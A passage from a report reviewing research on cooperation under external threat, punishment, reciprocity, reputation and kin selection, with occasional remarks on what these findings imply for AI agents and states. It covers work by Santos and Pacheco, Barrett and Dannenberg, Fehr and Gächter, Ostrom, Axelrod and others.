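The results at 10% are hardly a failure of cooperation. Apart from the advertisement, the players had nothing to gain from reaching the target, since they could expect 36 each by ignoring the danger. The result at 90% is more telling. Reaching the target was worth five times as much as giving nothing, yet half the groups missed it, most of them narrowly. The danger gave them a reason to cooperate, but each player could still gain by leaving more of the cost to the others. Huynh and colleagues show that a player who gives less than another in the same group always expects to finish with more, whether or not the group succeeds. (Most of the language-model agents they tested gave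 about the same amount at every risk above zero.)

Talking seems to help groups facing a shared risk. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when members could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Free riders did not change their behaviour, but people who were willing to contribute were less likely to give up after their group fell behind.

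### Copying successful players under risk

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape*, studied what happens when players copy successful behaviour instead of calculating. In their model, players from a large population meet in random groups, and each has an endowment. Cooperators pay an amount equal to a fixed share of it. If too few members of the group pay, everyone in the group loses the endowment with a set probability. One player's payment changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one contributor short. Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors if

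risk × (chance that the group is one contributor short) > share of the endowment paid

Suppose groups have six members, and at least three must contribute a tenth of their endowment. If *x* is the share of cooperators in the population, the chance that exactly two of a player's five partners contribute is 10*x*²(1 − *x*)³, which is never more than 35%. At a risk of 90%, cooperators earn more than defectors when they make up between 13% and 72% of the population. They die out if they start below 13%, but if they start above it, their share settles at about 72%, where enough people contribute that one more contribution is seldom needed. At any risk below 29%, cooperators always earn less and eventually disappear.

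Santos and Pacheco find that cooperation has the best chance in small groups that face a high risk. In a group of sixty that needs thirty contributions, the chance that the group is exactly one contribution short never rises much above 10%, so the risk would have to be about 97% before contributing could be worthwhile. They therefore prefer many local agreements to a single one that includes everybody.

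### Not knowing where the danger begins

The players in these games know how much they have to contribute to be safe. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested what happens when players do not know this. Students in groups of ten could each buy up to twenty chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid 5 cents to each member. If the pool contained fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

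If the other nine players contribute 15 chips each, a player who contributes nothing saves €6 but forgoes 75 cents in returns and loses €15 because the group misses the threshold. He is therefore better off contributing his share. But if the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, an extra €1 chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who contributes it. With the 5-cent return, he gets 20 cents for his euro. The ten players together get €2, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

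When the threshold was known, the groups avoided disaster in 18 of 20 games. In half of these games the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, but this did not make the groups less successful. When the threshold was unknown, the groups failed to avoid disaster in all 20 games. They contributed about half as many chips, and most players gave less than they had pledged.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much uncertainty about the threshold would prevent cooperation. If the possible thresholds span *w* chips, an extra €1 chip reduces the buyer's expected loss by 15 / *w* euros and costs him 95 cents after the 5-cent return. Reaching the safe level is therefore an equilibrium only if *w* is below about 15.8. The experimental results were close to this prediction. With a threshold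 between 145 and 155, four of the ten groups removed the risk completely, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. With a threshold between 140 and 160, no group avoided it.

Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argues that a threshold of this kind can hold a climate treaty together without any other penalty. But nobody knows the climate's thresholds that precisely, and states facing a shared danger from AI would have the same difficulty. Where the threshold is too uncertain to deter defection, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that the cooperating countries add other incentives, such as the trade restrictions that the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, imposes on countries that stay out.

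### Helping in order to look united

A group under attack might cooperate to drive the attacker away. *Reputation and Cooperation in Defence* (Hugh-Jones and Zultan, 2011) models an attacker who does not know how united a group is. In a few groups, everyone always helps, perhaps because they are relatives. Members of all other groups are selfish. In each round the attacker strikes one member at random, and another random member can make some sacrifice to help the victim. If that member helps, the attacker thinks the group may be united and moves on to another group. If not, the attacker knows the group is divided and keeps attacking it.

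A selfish member therefore has to compare the cost of helping now with the harm from future attacks. Let *A* be the harm to a victim whom nobody helps, *N* the size of the group, and *δ* the weight that members give to the next round relative to the current one. In each later round, the member has a 1 in *N* chance of being the victim. If the attacker can strike many times, helping is worthwhile up to a cost of nearly

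*δ* / (1 − *δ*) × *A* / *N*

In a group of ten with *δ* at 0.95, this comes to 1.9 times *A*. A selfish member would accept almost twice the harm of an attack to help someone else resist one. Unlike the warriors in Choi and Bowles's simulation, he does not need group selection to make this worthwhile. But a single refusal ends cooperation, because it reveals that the group is divided, and after that nobody has a reason to help.

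Hugh-Jones and Zultan extend the model to cases where the attacker watches how people treat each other before deciding whether to attack. Kindness in ordinary matters can then also deter an attack. This might explain why Americans gave more blood after the attacks of September 11, and why hundreds of volunteers came to clean up after the English riots of 2011. It would not explain why people help each other after an earthquake, since showing unity cannot prevent earthquakes.

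### Harm from defecting partners

In *The Dose of the Threat Makes the Resistance for Cooperation*, Cetin and Bingol (2018) argue that cooperation needs a moderate amount of threat. They simulated 100 agents that meet repeatedly in pairs and can play a prisoner's dilemma or refuse. Agents refuse partners they remember as defectors. Each agent inherits a tendency to defect and a limit on how many partners it can remember.

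With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, memory shrinks over the generations. A defector who refuses to play another defector misses out on a payoff of 1, and cooperators with good memories sometimes mistake each other for defectors. Once few agents can remember who defected, defectors take over. Cetin and Bingol then changed the payoffs so that a player whose partner defects loses 6 or 7. Agents that avoid defectors now do better, so memory grows and cooperation recovers. When almost everyone cooperates, memory shrinks again and defectors return, which can start another cycle. If a partner's defection does much more damage than this, or if the temptation to defect is large, cooperation fails.

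In Cetin and Bingol's simulation, the threat is the harm done by a defecting partner, although they describe it as coming from the environment. This report defines such a threat as internal, so the results are weak evidence about external threats. They are more relevant to how agents choose partners, and they suggest that the ability to detect defectors may decay where defectors do little damage.

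### When the danger goes to zero

None of these models includes a reason to cooperate once the danger has gone, such as fines or a partner's future help. Suppose the enemy in the example with three defenders attacks only with probability *q*. If both partners contribute, a defender's own contribution of 1 saves it 1.8 × *q* on average, so defence is an equilibrium only while *q* is above 56%. Below that, the three are also better off as a group without defences. In the collective-risk dilemma, a group also does better to keep its money when the risk is less than one half.

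In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, by contrast, when the threshold is known, reaching 150 chips is best for the group as long as disaster would cost each player more than €2.50. But a player who expects the others to do their share has a reason to join them only if disaster would cost him more than €5.25. When the loss is between these amounts, cooperation therefore fails even though the group would gain from it. Even with no danger, the group would gain from buying the cheap chips, which each cost 10 cents and earn the ten players 50 cents between them, but no player has a selfish reason to buy them.

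In Hugh-Jones and Zultan's model, the largest sacrifice that members will make for each other is proportional to the harm from an attack, so as that harm shrinks, they first stop giving the help that requires the most sacrifice. In Cetin and Bingol's simulation without threat, agents started with fairly good memories, and cooperation increased for a while before it collapsed. Agents like these might keep cooperating for some generations after the danger ended.

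Santos and Pacheco's model implies that a brief period of low risk can cause a lasting loss of cooperation. In the example with groups of six, the share of cooperators in the population falls whenever the risk is below 29%. If that share is below 13% when the risk returns to 90%, it keeps falling.

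## The view that punishment inside the group is enough

Punishment could keep people cooperating when no outside danger gives them a reason to. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that large groups need it. He thought that without a government, even the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or with help, so everyone has reason to distrust the others and strike first. People also have little reason to trust promises, because nobody can enforce them. He proposed that everyone agree to obey a sovereign, either one person or an assembly, with enough power to make people worse off for breaking an agreement than for keeping it.

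Hobbes thought a common enemy could unite people only temporarily. They may join together to win a war, he wrote, but once they no longer have a common enemy, their differing interests lead them to fight each other. On this view, a group needs to fear its own ruler rather than an outside enemy. Many later researchers have asked whether ordinary members can punish each other without a ruler.

### Fines in public goods games

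Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play a public goods game in groups of four. Each student received 20 tokens a round, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. Each student finished the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, some in one order and some in the other. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each of the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce the others' earnings. Each punishment point took away a tenth of what the target had earned that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, and ten points cost 30.

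The threat of punishment made a large difference to contributions, though it should have made none if players were selfish. Selfish players would not punish anyone in the last round, because punishing costs money and there is no later round in which to earn it back. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back to the first. The table shows average contributions out of 20, for groups that stayed together and for groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round.

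| | All ten rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| **Reshuffled groups, no punishment** | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| **Reshuffled groups, punishment** | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| **Stable groups, no punishment** | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| **Stable groups, punishment** | 17.0 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped in the first round after Fehr and Gächter introduced punishment, before anyone had used it, and dropped in the first round after they removed it. The students evidently expected free riders to be punished. In stable groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average did receive 6.8 punishment points on average, losing about two thirds of the round's earnings. But the sudden drop means that, if the punishment can disappear, such cooperation is no more durable than cooperation against an enemy.

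Some players punished even in the last round. Contributions were almost as high in extra sessions in which nobody met the same person twice, and Fehr and Gächter found the same pattern in a 2002 follow-up. They think people punish out of anger. In a questionnaire, people imagined contributing 16 francs and then meeting a group member who had contributed 2, and their median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Anger makes the threat of punishment credible, because an angry person may punish even at a loss. Someone who felt no anger would need another reason to punish.

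These groups faced no rival or hazard, so the experiments are good evidence that people can cooperate without an external threat, at least for an hour or two. They do not show where the readiness to punish came from, and if Bowles is right about ancient warfare, that readiness could also be a product of war.

### Whether punishment is worth its cost

Punishment destroys wealth, since both the punisher and the target lose. In the first round, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Stable groups were better off with punishment by the fourth round, while reshuffled groups needed nine rounds. In the last round, stable groups earned about 20% more with punishment than without it.

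Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton therefore tried a longer game. Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, reports that 207 people played in groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, and that some of them could pay one token to take three from another player. In the short game, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens a round. In the long game, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), the University of Nottingham's account of the study, players who expected a long game seldom had to punish anyone because the possibility of punishment was enough. Earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no future earnings to protect.

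The players could not tell who had punished them, but people in most real groups can, and they might want revenge. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) compared three versions of a 30-round game: one without punishment, one with a single chance per round to punish anonymously, and one in which players knew who had punished them and could retaliate as often as they could afford. In the last 15 rounds, average earnings were 22.7 without punishment, 27.7 with anonymous punishment and 24.3 with retaliation. Earnings with retaliation were not reliably higher than without punishment. Players who could retaliate contributed about as much as those who could not, but some of them spent the gains retaliating against each other.

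### The second-order problem

Someone who contributes but leaves the punishing to others benefits from an orderly group without the losses that come from punishing. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, and the original dilemma applies to it too, which is called the second-order problem. If players imitate whoever earns most, punishers should disappear, and then defectors can return. The group could also punish members who fail to punish, but members could leave that punishing to others as well.

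Competition between groups might solve the problem. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, note that in earlier models, altruism between unrelated people is stable only in small groups. But punishment is easier to sustain than other kinds of altruism, because once almost everyone cooperates, punishers have hardly anyone to punish and so are at little disadvantage. Even a slight advantage for cooperative groups over their rivals can then keep punishers common. If this were the only solution, though, punishment would depend on the theory of rival groups rather than be an alternative to it.

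*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) explains how cooperation can be sustained without rival groups. In its model, groups of 18 stay together for 25 rounds on average, and each member is either a punisher or not.

1. When the group first meets, each punisher pays to signal that she is willing to punish.
2. If enough others have signalled, the punishers contribute to the public good. Otherwise they defect and punish nobody.
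3. The punishers act together against anyone who did not contribute. If contributing costs 1, each of them pays 1.5 / *m*² per defector, where *m* is the number of punishers.
4. Non-punishers defect at first but contribute after they have suffered punishment, and everyone goes on contributing, apart from occasional lapses, as long as the group keeps punishing.

Under the formula in the third step, a lone punisher loses 1.5 by punishing one defector, while six punishers lose only 0.25 in total, because a defector who faces six people is unlikely to fight back.

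A punisher gains only if her group has just enough punishers. With fewer, her effort to signal is wasted, and with more, the others would have managed without her. Suppose she needs five others. If 1% of the population are punishers, the chance that exactly five of her 17 companions are punishers is less than one in a million. If 30% are, it is about 21%. In groups of unrelated people, punishers therefore die out when they are rare, but above a certain share they can settle at a stable level. The average member is then better off than in a population without punishers. To spread when rare, punishers need some relatedness within groups, which makes them meet each other more often than they would by chance. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles find that the modest relatedness in hunter-gatherer groups is enough.

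A group can also pay for enforcement in advance, as a town pays for its police. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues studied this in a five-player game in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (2011). Each player can contribute 1 to a project, which gives the other four a total of 3. Before that, each can pay 0.7 into a punishment fund, and every payment adds 0.7 to the fine for each offender. A player can also stay out of the game and earn 1. The table shows what a player earns if the other four contribute to both the project and the fund.

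| Player's choice | Fund fines only those who skip the project | Fund also fines those who skip the fund |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay for both** | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Pay for the project only** | 2 | −0.8 |
| **Pay for neither** | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **Stay out** | 1 | 1 |

In the first case, players earn the most by paying only for the project, so they stop supporting the fund. In the second, they earn the most by paying for both. Individual punishers would find it hard to achieve the same result, because when everybody contributes they cannot tell who would be unwilling to punish. Unwilling players can then slowly become more common until defectors face little opposition. Payments into a fund are visible even when there are no defectors. But the fund always costs each member 0.7, leaving them with 1.3, whereas individual punishers with nobody to punish would earn 2 each.

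In this model, neither individual punishment nor a fund can take hold unless players are free to stay out. Boyd and Mathew (2007), in *A Narrow Road to Cooperation*, explain that if everyone defects, the project yields nothing and people do better on their own. Once most have left, a few contributors can work together profitably, and punishers have a chance to establish themselves before defectors return. This solution is less useful for something like a stable climate, which nobody can opt out of sharing.

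### Foragers who resist being ruled

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999) that nomadic foragers are equal because they punish anyone who tries to dominate them. If a man boasts or gives orders, the others mock him, ignore him or move away. If he is violent and will not stop, they may expel or kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weaker majority dominates the strong.

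Foragers punish cheating in similar ways. Colin Turnbull, who lived among the Mbuti of the Congo forest in the 1950s, described a man called Cephu who secretly set up his hunting net in front of everyone else's to catch the animals first. The rest of the camp ridiculed him and took his meat. When he threatened to leave with his own band, they laughed. His band was too small to hunt well with nets, so losing his partners would have hurt him far more than losing the meat.

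The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues in *The Goodness Paradox* (2019) that executions changed human nature. Once language let men plan together, he says, they could kill a bully at little risk to themselves. Over some 300,000 years this would have removed many of the most hot-tempered men from the population. Wrangham compares the result to domestication. People have smaller faces than their ancestors, as dogs do compared with wolves, and they are much slower than chimpanzees to attack companions. If he is right, much of the calm within human groups comes from past punishment and does not depend on having an enemy today.

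Archaeologists can rarely tell an execution from a murder, so the theory is hard to test. Nearly half of Fry and Söderberg's societies had no recorded group killings. This counts against Wrangham's theory but doesn't refute it, because groups sometimes avoided a feud by asking one of the offender's relatives to kill him, and such an execution might not be recorded as a group killing. Even rare executions could have had a large effect over 12,000 generations.

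### Shared pastures and canals

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of farmers and fishers who managed a shared resource themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, where written rules date back to 1483, a family may send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it can feed through the winter. A local official fines families that send more and keeps half of each fine, so he earns money by enforcing the rule. Sigmund and colleagues see such arrangements as real-world examples of a punishment fund.

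Most of the lasting communities used what Ostrom called graduated sanctions, which start small and grow if the offender persists. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone taking grass or wood from the common land out of season might ask only for sake, while a repeat offender could face exclusion from village life. Ostrom thought a mild penalty was often enough to get an occasional offender to follow the rules again, and that it reassured the others that they were not the only ones obeying them. A mild penalty probably also gives less cause for revenge than a harsh one.

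These communities did face some outside pressure. Törbel's rules, for example, also barred newcomers from using the pastures. But the villagers could have ruined the pastures on their own, and their rules worked in ordinary years as well as bad ones. Ostrom's cases are some of the best evidence that punishment can sustain cooperation for many generations, although nearly all involve small groups of neighbours who depended on the same land or water.

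### Punishing people who cooperate

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter repeated the public goods game with punishment in 16 cities and reported the results in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In every city, people punished those who contributed less than they did. In some cities, including Athens, Muscat and Riyadh, they also often punished people who had contributed as much or more. With punishment available, average contributions were about 18 tokens out of 20 in Boston and about 6 in Athens.

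Revenge may explain part of this. A free rider who has paid a fine may suspect that the most generous members imposed it and punish them in the next round. Such punishment was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Punishment seems to work best where people already agree on who deserves it.

Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, however harmful, as long as departing from it leaves an individual worse off than conforming. So punishment may be enough to keep a group following a rule, but it does not explain why the group has a cooperative rule.

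### Detection, penalties and power

Members also have to know who defected. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) ran long public goods games in which players observed contributions either perfectly or imperfectly. With perfect information, harsher punishment led to higher earnings. With imperfect information, ordinary punishment lowered earnings even in the long run, and very severe punishment only restored them to roughly the level without punishment. Defection was easy to detect in many of the communities Ostrom studied. Where farmers took turns using an irrigation canal, the next in line had a strong reason to watch the one before him.

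The penalty must also exceed what the offender gains. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a player who keeps all 20 tokens gains 12, so the others have to take more than 12 from him. They cannot do this to someone who has nothing to lose or can leave, which may limit sanctions among AI agents. Similarly, a penalty that nobody can impose will not make an AI company keep its pledges.

Hobbes's solution creates a member whom nobody can punish. His sovereign makes no promise to the subjects and so cannot break one, and Hobbes accepted this because he thought even a bad ruler was better than civil war. John Locke replied in 1689 that it would be foolish for people to protect themselves from polecats and foxes but think it safe to be devoured by lions. A punishment fund has the same weakness, since Sigmund and colleagues do not say who controls the people who run it. Boehm's foragers could rely on everyone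 else to unite against a bully, but only because no single man could defeat the rest, and a chief with a full granary and armed followers had much less to fear from ridicule.

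## The view that repeated dealings and relatedness are enough

People often cooperate without a common enemy or a police force. A baker sells her customers full-weight loaves because she wants them to come back, and a mother feeds her child although nobody would fine her for eating the food herself. Biologists explain the baker's honesty by repeated dealings and the mother's care by relatedness. On the fourth view, these two mechanisms, along with reputation and the freedom to choose partners, can sustain cooperation in a group that faces no danger and pays nobody to punish defectors.

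### The chance of another round

In a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting always earns more. Now suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability *δ*, the continuation probability. Each cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for good. The expected number of rounds is 1 / (1 − *δ*), so two cooperating players each expect a total of 3 / (1 − *δ*). A player who defects at once gets 5, and then 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

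3 / (1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ* / (1 − *δ*)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*δ*, or

*δ* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = ½

If the chance of another round is exactly one half, the players expect two rounds in all, and cooperating and defecting each bring a total of 6. At 90%, they expect ten rounds, and cooperating brings 30, compared with 14 for defecting. Punishing the other player requires no sacrifice, since defecting is the best reply to a partner who will keep defecting.

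Sustaining cooperation with a more forgiving player requires a higher *δ*. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. A partner can exploit this by defecting every other round, earning 5 and 0 alternately. Steady cooperation earns at least as much only if *δ* is two thirds or more.

The players must also not know which round is the last. If they do, the backward reasoning that rules out punishment among selfish players will lead them to defect from the start. García and van Veelen, in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), mention an exception for simple players. A program too small to count the rounds cannot tell which is the last, so it may keep cooperating even in a game of fixed length.

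Vampire bats may be a natural example. A bat starves after about three nights without blood, and bats often share their meals with roostmates that have not fed. When Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson tested captive bats in 2013, the amount of food a bat had received from a partner predicted how much it gave that partner far better than kinship did.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

Always defecting is also an equilibrium, however likely the two players are to meet again. By the folk theorem, any feasible pair of average payoffs can arise in equilibrium if the players are likely enough to meet again and each gets at least what mutual defection would bring.

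Some of these equilibria are unfair. Suppose one player always cooperates while the other defects every second round. The first averages about 1.5 a round and the second about 4. If any departure from this pattern makes both players defect permanently and get 1 a round, neither gains by departing once *δ* is above about 84%. Repetition can sustain exploitative relationships as well as fair ones, and the theorem does not predict which kind a group will reach.

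### Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs to play the repeated game against each other. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each game lasted 200 rounds. Fourteen programs and one that moved at random took part, and tit-for-tat won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 62 entries, which tit-for-tat also won.

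Tit-for-tat never defects more often than its partner, so it cannot beat anyone in a single match. It won on total points because it did well with every program that would cooperate. García and Traulsen (2025) note in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* that a tournament with other rules could have had a very different winner. The result also depended on which programs were entered. Kenney (2023) recounts in *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* that a program that waits for two defections before it retaliates would have won the first tournament. Someone entered it in the second, and it finished outside the top third because other programs exploited its slowness to retaliate.

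Axelrod also showed how reciprocity could start among defectors. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a tit-for-tat player earns 30 points with another tit-for-tat player and 9 with a defector, while defectors earn 10 with each other. So a lone tit-for-tat player does worse than the defectors around him, but he does better than them if about 5% of his games are with other tit-for-tat players. A few families who mostly deal with each other could therefore be enough to start reciprocity.

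Axelrod's best-known historical example comes from the trenches of the First World War, where British and German units, against their commanders' wishes, often held their fire as long as the other side did. The same units faced each other for weeks, so each could expect retaliation for any attack. The truces broke down when the high commands ordered regular raids.

### Reputation

People also help strangers whom they will never meet again. They may gain from this if others hear about it and treat them better, which biologists call indirect reciprocity. Nowak's *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* gives a simple condition. Let *c* be the cost of helping, *b* the benefit to the person helped, and *q* the chance of knowing someone's reputation. Reputation can sustain cooperation if

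*q* > *c* / *b*

If the person helped gains three times what the helper gives up, cooperation requires people to know each other's record at least a third of the time. They also need to agree on what counts as bad behaviour. If refusing to help a known cheat damages one's own reputation, people will keep helping cheats. The biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight rules for judging others that keep cooperation stable, and all eight allow a person in good standing to refuse to help someone in bad standing without losing that good standing.

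The economic historian Avner Greif argued that reputation supported trade among the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh-century Mediterranean. They entrusted goods to overseas agents whom courts could not easily reach, and they shared news of any agent who cheated. An agent who stole one cargo could expect to lose the business of the whole community. Other historians have since argued that the merchants relied on courts more than Greif thought.

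### Relatives

A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives may carry the same gene. According to the rule that the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, this happens if

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *r* is relatedness, roughly the extra chance that two individuals share a gene because they have recent ancestors in common. It is one half for full siblings and one eighth for first cousins. Helping a brother can therefore evolve if he gains more than twice what the helper gives up, and helping a cousin if the cousin gains more than eight times as much. Clones have a relatedness of 1, as copies of one AI model arguably do, so among them any help that brings more than it costs can spread.

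Relatedness can take the place of repetition in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose everyone cooperates, everyone plays a single round with a relative, and a mutant gene for defection appears. A carrier's partner also carries the gene with probability *r*, in which case both get 1. Otherwise the carrier gets 5. The gene fails to spread if

3 ≥ 5 × (1 − *r*) + *r*, or *r* ≥ ½

This is the calculation for repeated play with *r* in place of *δ*. A defector loses in repeated play because his partner will respond, and among relatives because his partner is likely to be a defector too.

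Insect colonies are the usual example of cooperation between relatives, but in many of them workers also police one another. Honeybee workers can lay eggs that develop into males, and other workers eat most of these eggs. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs in species where other workers destroyed more of the eggs, even though the workers in those species were less closely related. Relatedness probably explains why such colonies exist, but it does not make policing unnecessary.

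### Choosing and leaving partners

Reciprocity is less effective if defectors can leave and cheat someone else, but cooperators can leave too. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, simulated both possibilities in populations of 100. Helping lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by *b*. After each round, a pair separates by chance with probability 1 − *δ*, and either player can also choose to leave. Everyone without a partner gets a new one at random, and neither knows the other's past.

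If everybody in such a population cooperated from the first round, a player could defect, leave, and do the same to the next partner. With *b* at 3, he would earn 3 every round while the others earned 2. No equilibrium can therefore begin with cooperation, so new partners have to go through a kind of probation. In the simplest version, both defect in the first round and cooperate afterwards, and each leaves if the other defects again.

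With *b* at 3 and *δ* at 0.8, players who follow this rule average 1.6 a round. Someone who sits out the probation, defects once and moves on averages 1.33, because he keeps having to start again. In general, one round of probation is enough if

*δ* × (*b* − 1) ≥ 1

which for *b* at 3 means a continuation probability of at least one half. If nobody could leave, one third would do. When the future is shorter, or helping brings less benefit, probation has to last longer.

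Although the option to leave makes cooperation harder to sustain in this respect, people cooperated more when they had it. Across benefits from 1 to 6 and continuation probabilities from 1% to 95%, the average amount of cooperation was 42% higher with the option, and it was not lower for any combination. Graser and colleagues caution that the exact figure depends on the range they chose. Cooperators stay together once they find each other, so the people looking for partners are disproportionately defectors, who mostly end up with one another.

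### Is losing a partner a threat?

Graser and colleagues write that cooperation in such games rests on "the threat of punishment", meaning that a partner will defect or leave. This description is fair, since the baker is honest partly because she would otherwise lose customers. If losing customers counts as a threat, then reciprocity, reputation and partner choice all depend on threats, and the third and fourth views are more alike than they first appear.

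The threat to leave a dishonest partner is still internal, so it does not support the idea that a group needs an enemy or a flood. Someone who fines another player in a public goods game gives up money to make that player poorer, which creates the second-order problem, whereas a customer who leaves a dishonest baker does so for his own benefit. Graser and colleagues prove that, in a population of defectors and two kinds of reciprocator, reciprocators who leave defectors earn more than those who stay and defect in return, unless defectors are so common that they are already on course to take over. But leaving works only if another partner is available.

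The Maghribi merchants are a borderline case of self-sacrificing punishment. A merchant who avoided a known cheat was protecting himself, but one who turned down a skilled agent because of what he had done to somebody else may have given up a benefit to punish the agent.

Hamilton's rule does not require a threat. A worker bee keeps feeding her sisters even if they do not feed her, and the gene for this behavior spreads even though no bee faces a threat for failing to do so. This case challenges the claim that all cooperation depends on a threat.

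Classifying the loss of a partner as internal also changes the prediction about what ends cooperation. Cooperation that depends on an enemy should weaken when the enemy is beaten, while cooperation that depends on future dealings should weaken when the players expect to part, which an outside danger could lead them to expect. Suppose two players have a 60% chance of playing another round after each one, enough for cooperation at the usual payoffs. If a new enemy has a 20% chance of killing one of them before each round, whatever they do, the chance of another round drops to 48%, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium.

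### Why no cooperative state lasts for good

The most serious objection is that repetition can produce cooperation but cannot preserve it. Robert Boyd and Jeffrey Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy, meaning one that never chooses at random, is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the players are likely enough to meet again. A common strategy can drive out a rare one only if the two earn different amounts, and some rare strategy always behaves exactly like the common one when no other strategy is present. Selection cannot remove that rare strategy, which may behave very differently towards a third.

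In *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005) studied a population with three strategies: tit-for-tat, always cooperating and always defecting. The table shows each strategy's total earnings at the usual payoffs when the continuation probability is 90%.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always cooperate | Against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
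| **Always cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Imhof and colleagues found that the population cycles from defection to tit-for-tat, then to unconditional cooperation, and back to defection. They gave tit-for-tat a slightly lower payoff because keeping track of a partner takes some effort, so unconditional cooperators had a slight advantage once the defectors had gone. García and van Veelen showed in 2016 that even without this difference in payoff, cooperation decays through what they call indirect invasions.

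1. Everyone plays tit-for-tat. A defector would earn 14 where the others earn 30, so defection cannot spread.
2. A mutant appears that always cooperates. It earns 30 like everyone else, because nobody defects and there is nothing to retaliate against. Its share of the population rises and falls by chance.
3. If that share happens to rise above 44%, a defector earns more than 30 on average and begins to spread. If hardly any tit-for-tat players are left, defectors take over completely, and everyone earns 10.
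4. A mutant appears that defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Among defectors it also defects all the time and earns 10, so its share drifts too.
5. Once about a tenth of the population would return a favour in this way, a player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies his partner earns more than the defectors. Cooperation spreads again, and in time unconditional cooperators reappear.

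García and van Veelen report that in their simulations, indirect invasions caused more than 80% of the moves out of an equilibrium when the population was larger than 500, and up to all of them at 1,000. They doubt that cleverer players would escape the cycle, because their proof covers every strategy that responds to the history of play in a definite way, including strategies that no computer could run. They argue that which new strategies tend to appear matters more than how clever the players are.

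Reputation does not prevent such cycles either. In the simulations of *Cooperation under Indirect Reciprocity and Imitative Trust*, average earnings kept swinging between zero and the maximum. *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization* describes populations in which reputation first makes cooperation common and then splits people into opposing camps, after which defectors can invade.

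Models differ widely in how often populations cooperate. With three strategies, Imhof and colleagues found that a population can spend nearly all its time at tit-for-tat. García and Traulsen object that two of the three strategies are cooperative, which biases the model towards cooperation. When they included every strategy that responds to the partner's last move, they found somewhat less cooperation. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, put no limit on the strategies that could appear, and found that populations with random matching defected considerably more often than they cooperated. In Graser and colleagues' simulations, cooperation averaged only about 79% even under the most favourable conditions, with the option to leave.

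*In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2019) also reports that slightly reducing the payoff of complicated strategies can leave average cooperation anywhere between zero and its level without the reduction. *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies* (Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami, 2010) finds that changing the mutation rate, or how fast individuals replace each other, can determine whether a population evolves towards cooperation or defection. Cooperation comes and goes in all these models, but we cannot tell from them how long it would last in any real group.

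### When the payoffs evolve too

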